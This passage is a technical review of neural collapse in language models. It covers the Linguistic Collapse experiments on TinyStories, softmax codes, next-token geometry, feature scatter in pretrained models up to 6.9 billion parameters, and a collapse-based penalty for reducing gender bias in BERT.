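*Linguistic Collapse*, by Wu and Papyan, lists four conditions under which collapse normally appears and says that language modelling meets none of them. Vocabularies are too large relative to the features, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has 128,000. Token frequencies are also very unequal. In TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Most language models are also trained on their data only once or a few times, so training stops long before the error could reach zero.

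TinyStories does not meet the remaining condition, that similar inputs should have the same label. Over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma. A model that always predicts a comma after this opening is therefore wrong a quarter of the time, however long it trains.

This kind of ambiguity also makes NC1 and NC2 incompatible. A network computes one feature for a context, whatever token comes next, so that feature belongs to the class of the comma and to the class of every other token that follows the same context in the data. If each class shrank to a point, these points would have to coincide, and the class means could not spread out.

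### More classes than dimensions

The size of the vocabulary rules out a simplex even without ambiguity, because a simplex for C classes needs C−1 dimensions. We can also work out how far the best arrangement must be from a simplex. Let G be the C × C matrix of cosines between C unit vectors with p coordinates. Its eigenvalues add up to C, and at most p of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least C²/p. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Taking away the C ones on the diagonal, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least

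(C − p) / (p(C − 1)).

For the 29,233 tokens in TinyStories and features with 1,024 coordinates, the typical cosine between two class means has a magnitude of at least 0.03, whereas the cosine in a simplex is −0.00003. With 64 coordinates, the typical magnitude is at least 0.12. Wide models can therefore still keep most class means nearly perpendicular to each other.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe an arrangement they call a softmax code, which replaces the simplex when every feature and weight vector has length 1. A softmax code maximizes the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). In two dimensions, it consists of evenly spaced points on a circle, and this distance is 1 − cos(2π/C) for C classes, or 0.19 for ten. A simplex for ten classes,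 which needs nine dimensions, has a distance of 1.11.

Jiang and colleagues proved that this arrangement is optimal in an unconstrained features model as the temperature in the loss goes to zero. Under some further technical conditions, NC1 and NC3 also hold, so all examples of a class still merge. A ResNet18 with only ten feature coordinates approached the predicted geometry on CIFAR-100 when the temperature was small. When there were many classes, networks trained with weight decay instead of fixed vector lengths did not produce equally long, equally spaced vectors.

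In a simplex, swapping two classes changes none of the distances. A softmax code usually has some pairs closer than others, so it matters which class goes where. Trained networks tended to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, near each other, and they performed worse when forced to use a different assignment. With many classes, full collapse can therefore preserve similarity between labels, though it still erases differences between subgroups under one label.

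### 230 models trained on children's stories

For *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan trained 230 models on TinyStories, a set of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using roughly the vocabulary of a child. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 feature coordinates. Training ran for up to ten epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1, and the stronger decay brought the models closer to collapse.

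Larger and longer-trained models scored better on most collapse measures, and these measures went along with lower validation loss. Since size and training time improve almost everything at once, Wu and Papyan also compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The last two columns of the table give the results of this comparison:

| Measure | Change with scale | R² with validation loss, 21 copies | p-value |
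| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation within classes (NC1) | fell | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Variation in the lengths of class means (NC2) | fell | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Variation in the cosines between class means (NC2) | rose | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Variation in the log distances between class-mean directions | fell | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Average cosine between class mean and weight vector (NC3) | no clear trend with size | 0.32 | 0.006 |
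| Variation in that cosine | fell with width, rose with depth | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule (NC4) | rose | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With seven tests, a cautious p-value threshold is about 0.007. Three measures meet it, but NC1, the measure that matters for subgroups, does not. The copies were also small and trained for a single epoch.

The NC1 trend across model sizes is also hard to interpret because the measure depends on scale. The researchers divided the average variance of two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means, instead of the square used by Galanti and colleagues. The fourth power emphasises pairs of tokens that are easy to confuse, but it also means that doubling the length of every feature cuts the measure to a quarter, even though the geometry is the same. The class means did grow longer with width and training, so at least part of the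 fall in NC1 could come from length alone.

A rough calculation suggests that the classes had hardly collapsed. In the most trained model, the average class mean was about 107 units from the centre, and two perpendicular means of that length have a squared distance of about 23,000. Multiplying this by the modified measure, which averaged 0.00018, gives an ordinary class-distance normalised variance of about 4. In a collapsed network it would be close to 0. The calculation is rough because it combines averages over many different tokens.

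Wu and Papyan also looked at words with several meanings, which are the clearest case of subgroups in a language model. The class means of 15 such words, including "bank", "spring" and "ring", were on average 81 units from the centre, compared with 107 for all tokens. We would expect this if the meanings remained separate. For example, if two equally common meanings have perpendicular means of the same length, the class mean is 71% as long as either. However, many of the 15 words are common ("left", "well", "light"), and common tokens tend to have shorter class means anyway.

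### When two contexts allow the same words

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) give each distinct context a list of next-word probabilities, instead of treating each occurrence of the context as a separate example. The words with a probability above zero form the context's support. They analyse an unconstrained features model as its penalties shrink to zero, as a stand-in for very long training. They assume that the features have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words.

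For two words z and z′ in the support, the scores settle at

score(z) − score(z′) = log(p_z / p_z′),

so the model predicts the right frequencies. The lead of these words over words outside the support grows without limit. This growing part depends only on which words can follow, not on how often they do. Relative to the rest of the feature, it eventually dominates, and any two contexts with the same support end up pointing in the same direction.

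Suppose the same words can follow "I really love" and "I really hate", but "dogs" is nine times as likely as "spiders" after the first, and the reverse holds after the second. The score for "dogs" minus the score for "spiders" is then 2.2 in the first context and −2.2 in the second, and these differences stay the same while the features become almost parallel. The last layer still distinguishes the contexts, although the angle between their features would suggest that they had merged. If each next word were equally likely after both contexts, the next-word loss would not keep the two features apart. The model could still use the difference later in the sentence, because a transformer predicts later words from its earlier layers' vectors for "love" and "hate", not from the final feature at this position.

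Contexts that share only some next words become partly aligned. As an approximation, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues take the similarity of two contexts with supports S_1 and S_2 to be

|S_1 ∩ S_2| − |S_1||S_2| / V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 104 words and three in each support, this gives a cosine of 1 for identical supports, 0.66 for two shared words, 0.31 for one and −0.03 for none. A four-layer transformer trained on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories matched the predicted pattern well. "Boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She", for example, had similar features. These tests used tiny vocabularies and trained almost to the lowest possible loss, which large language models do not reach.

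The same approach helps explain how categories of meaning arise without labels. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" and decomposes the centred table of which subjects follow which attributes. The strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the next mainly separated mammals from other animals. Their analysis predicts that a network learns the strongest directions first.

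Long contexts are almost always unique, so each has only one observed next word. The theory then again predicts ordinary collapse, in which every context followed by "bank" gets the same feature. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis designed their artificial languages to test this case. In the transformers, groupings by meaning appeared early in training and then faded. The same fading occurred in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors, scales the sum to length 1 and classifies it. Without the scaling, the simple model kept its groupings by meaning. However, both kinds of model saw the same examples many times, while a large language model may see most of its text only once.

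### Pretrained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters

In pretrained language models, the features of contexts that share a next word remain widely scattered. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text. In 13 of them, between 79% and 91% of the features' total variance lay among contexts with the same next token; in GPT-2 XL, 69% did. For the 13 models, the plain ratio tr Σ_W / tr Σ_B was therefore roughly 4 to 11, whereas it was below 0.01 in the collapsed image classifiers.

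The share did not fall consistently with model size. Abrahao found that an extra power of distance, like the one in *Linguistic Collapse*, had created a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the work. The main measurements come from the second-to-last layer, so they may understate collapse in the final features.

Training did not steadily reduce the scatter either. In the Pythia models, the share of variance within tokens dropped to about 67% during the first thousand steps, then rose above 83% as the models' predictions kept improving. In OLMo-2, another public model, the share was 73% after about a billion tokens of training and 80% after four trillion. Broad word categories also behaved differently from those in the artificial languages. Their share of the variance peaked early and then shrank, but partly recovered in OLMo-2 and four of six Pythia models.

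Abrahao argues that the scatter has to remain because the model needs it to store information about the context. The supporting theorem concerns a category of two words, a and b. Let q be the average probability of a when the next word is one of the two, I the information (in nats) that the feature carries about the choice, and R an upper limit on the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The average squared distance D of the features from their mean then satisfies

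D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R².

If half of the contexts favour a over b by 90% to 10% and the other half favour b by the same margin, I is 0.37 and D must be at least 1.5/R², because a linear last layer can give two contexts different probabilities only if their features differ.

The bound still allows collapse within a single token's class. A model that had memorised its training text could put every context followed by token a at one point and every context followed by token b at another. Uncertainty is a better reason to expect scatter within a token's class. The word "dog" follows some contexts nine times in ten and others one time in ten, so a model with accurate probabilities must give these contexts different features even though they share a next word.

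It is less clear how much of the scatter reflects meaning. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, the spread between the mean features of different tokens in a category increased with the information needed to choose among them. One model's information estimates also predicted the spread in another model. But the scatter among contexts with the same next token showed no such relationship. Testing whether this scatter separates the meanings of "bank" would require labeling the contexts by meaning and comparing Σ_sub with Σ_in.

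### Gender words in BERT

Some researchers have tried to use collapse to make language models fairer. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024), Xu, Chen and colleagues compared BERT, which predicts hidden words in a text, with three versions that other researchers had trained to show less gender bias: Mabel, ASE and BEC. For each of 425 gender-related words, they computed the cosine between the word's weight vector and its centred class mean. Their main measure is the standard deviation of these cosines across the words.

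It fell in all three versions, from 0.096 to 0.070 for Mabel, from 0.063 to 0.056 for ASE and from 0.062 to 0.056 for BEC. The other collapse measures gave mixed results. NC1, for example, improved for Mabel but worsened for ASE and BEC.

The link to collapse is weak, because the standard deviation is zero whenever all the cosines are equal, even if every weight vector is perpendicular to its class mean. The standard deviation also doesn't measure whether the contexts of a word have merged. In *Linguistic Collapse*, it had no relationship with validation loss among models of equal size. The change also wasn't always specific to gender. For ASE, the measure fell by 0.013 on randomly chosen words, nearly twice as much as on gender words.

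The measure may still be useful as a training penalty. Xu and colleagues added it to the loss while fine-tuning each of the three versions and tested the results on several bias benchmarks:

| Model | Preference for stereotypes (50% is neutral) | Gender gap in association with professions | Accuracy gap on pronouns (F1 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mabel | 56.9% → 55.4% | 0.040 → 0.008 | 23.7 → 16.9 |
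| ASE | 57.3% → 56.4% | 0.241 → 0.048 | 31.0 → 27.1 |
| BEC | 58.3% → 57.9% | 0.051 → 0.029 | 23.7 → 21.9 |

The last column shows how much better a model links pronouns to occupations when the sentence fits a gender stereotype. More than half of Mabel's improvement came from lower scores on the stereotypical sentences. Performance on most general language tasks changed little, but Mabel's accuracy on one logical inference test fell from 64.3% to 60.7%.

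The penalty also reduced bias when used alone. When the researchers fine-tuned ordinary BERT to predict hidden pronouns, adding the penalty lowered its preference for stereotypes from 58.7% to 57.2%. In a t-SNE plot of the scores for "himself", "herself", "father" and "mother", words of the same gender clustered together without the penalty, but the four words formed separate, tighter clusters with it. Each word is a different class, so the plot shows weaker grouping by gender between classes. The experiments did not test merging within a class, where, for example, contexts about women and contexts about men would have the same feature when the hidden word was "doctor".
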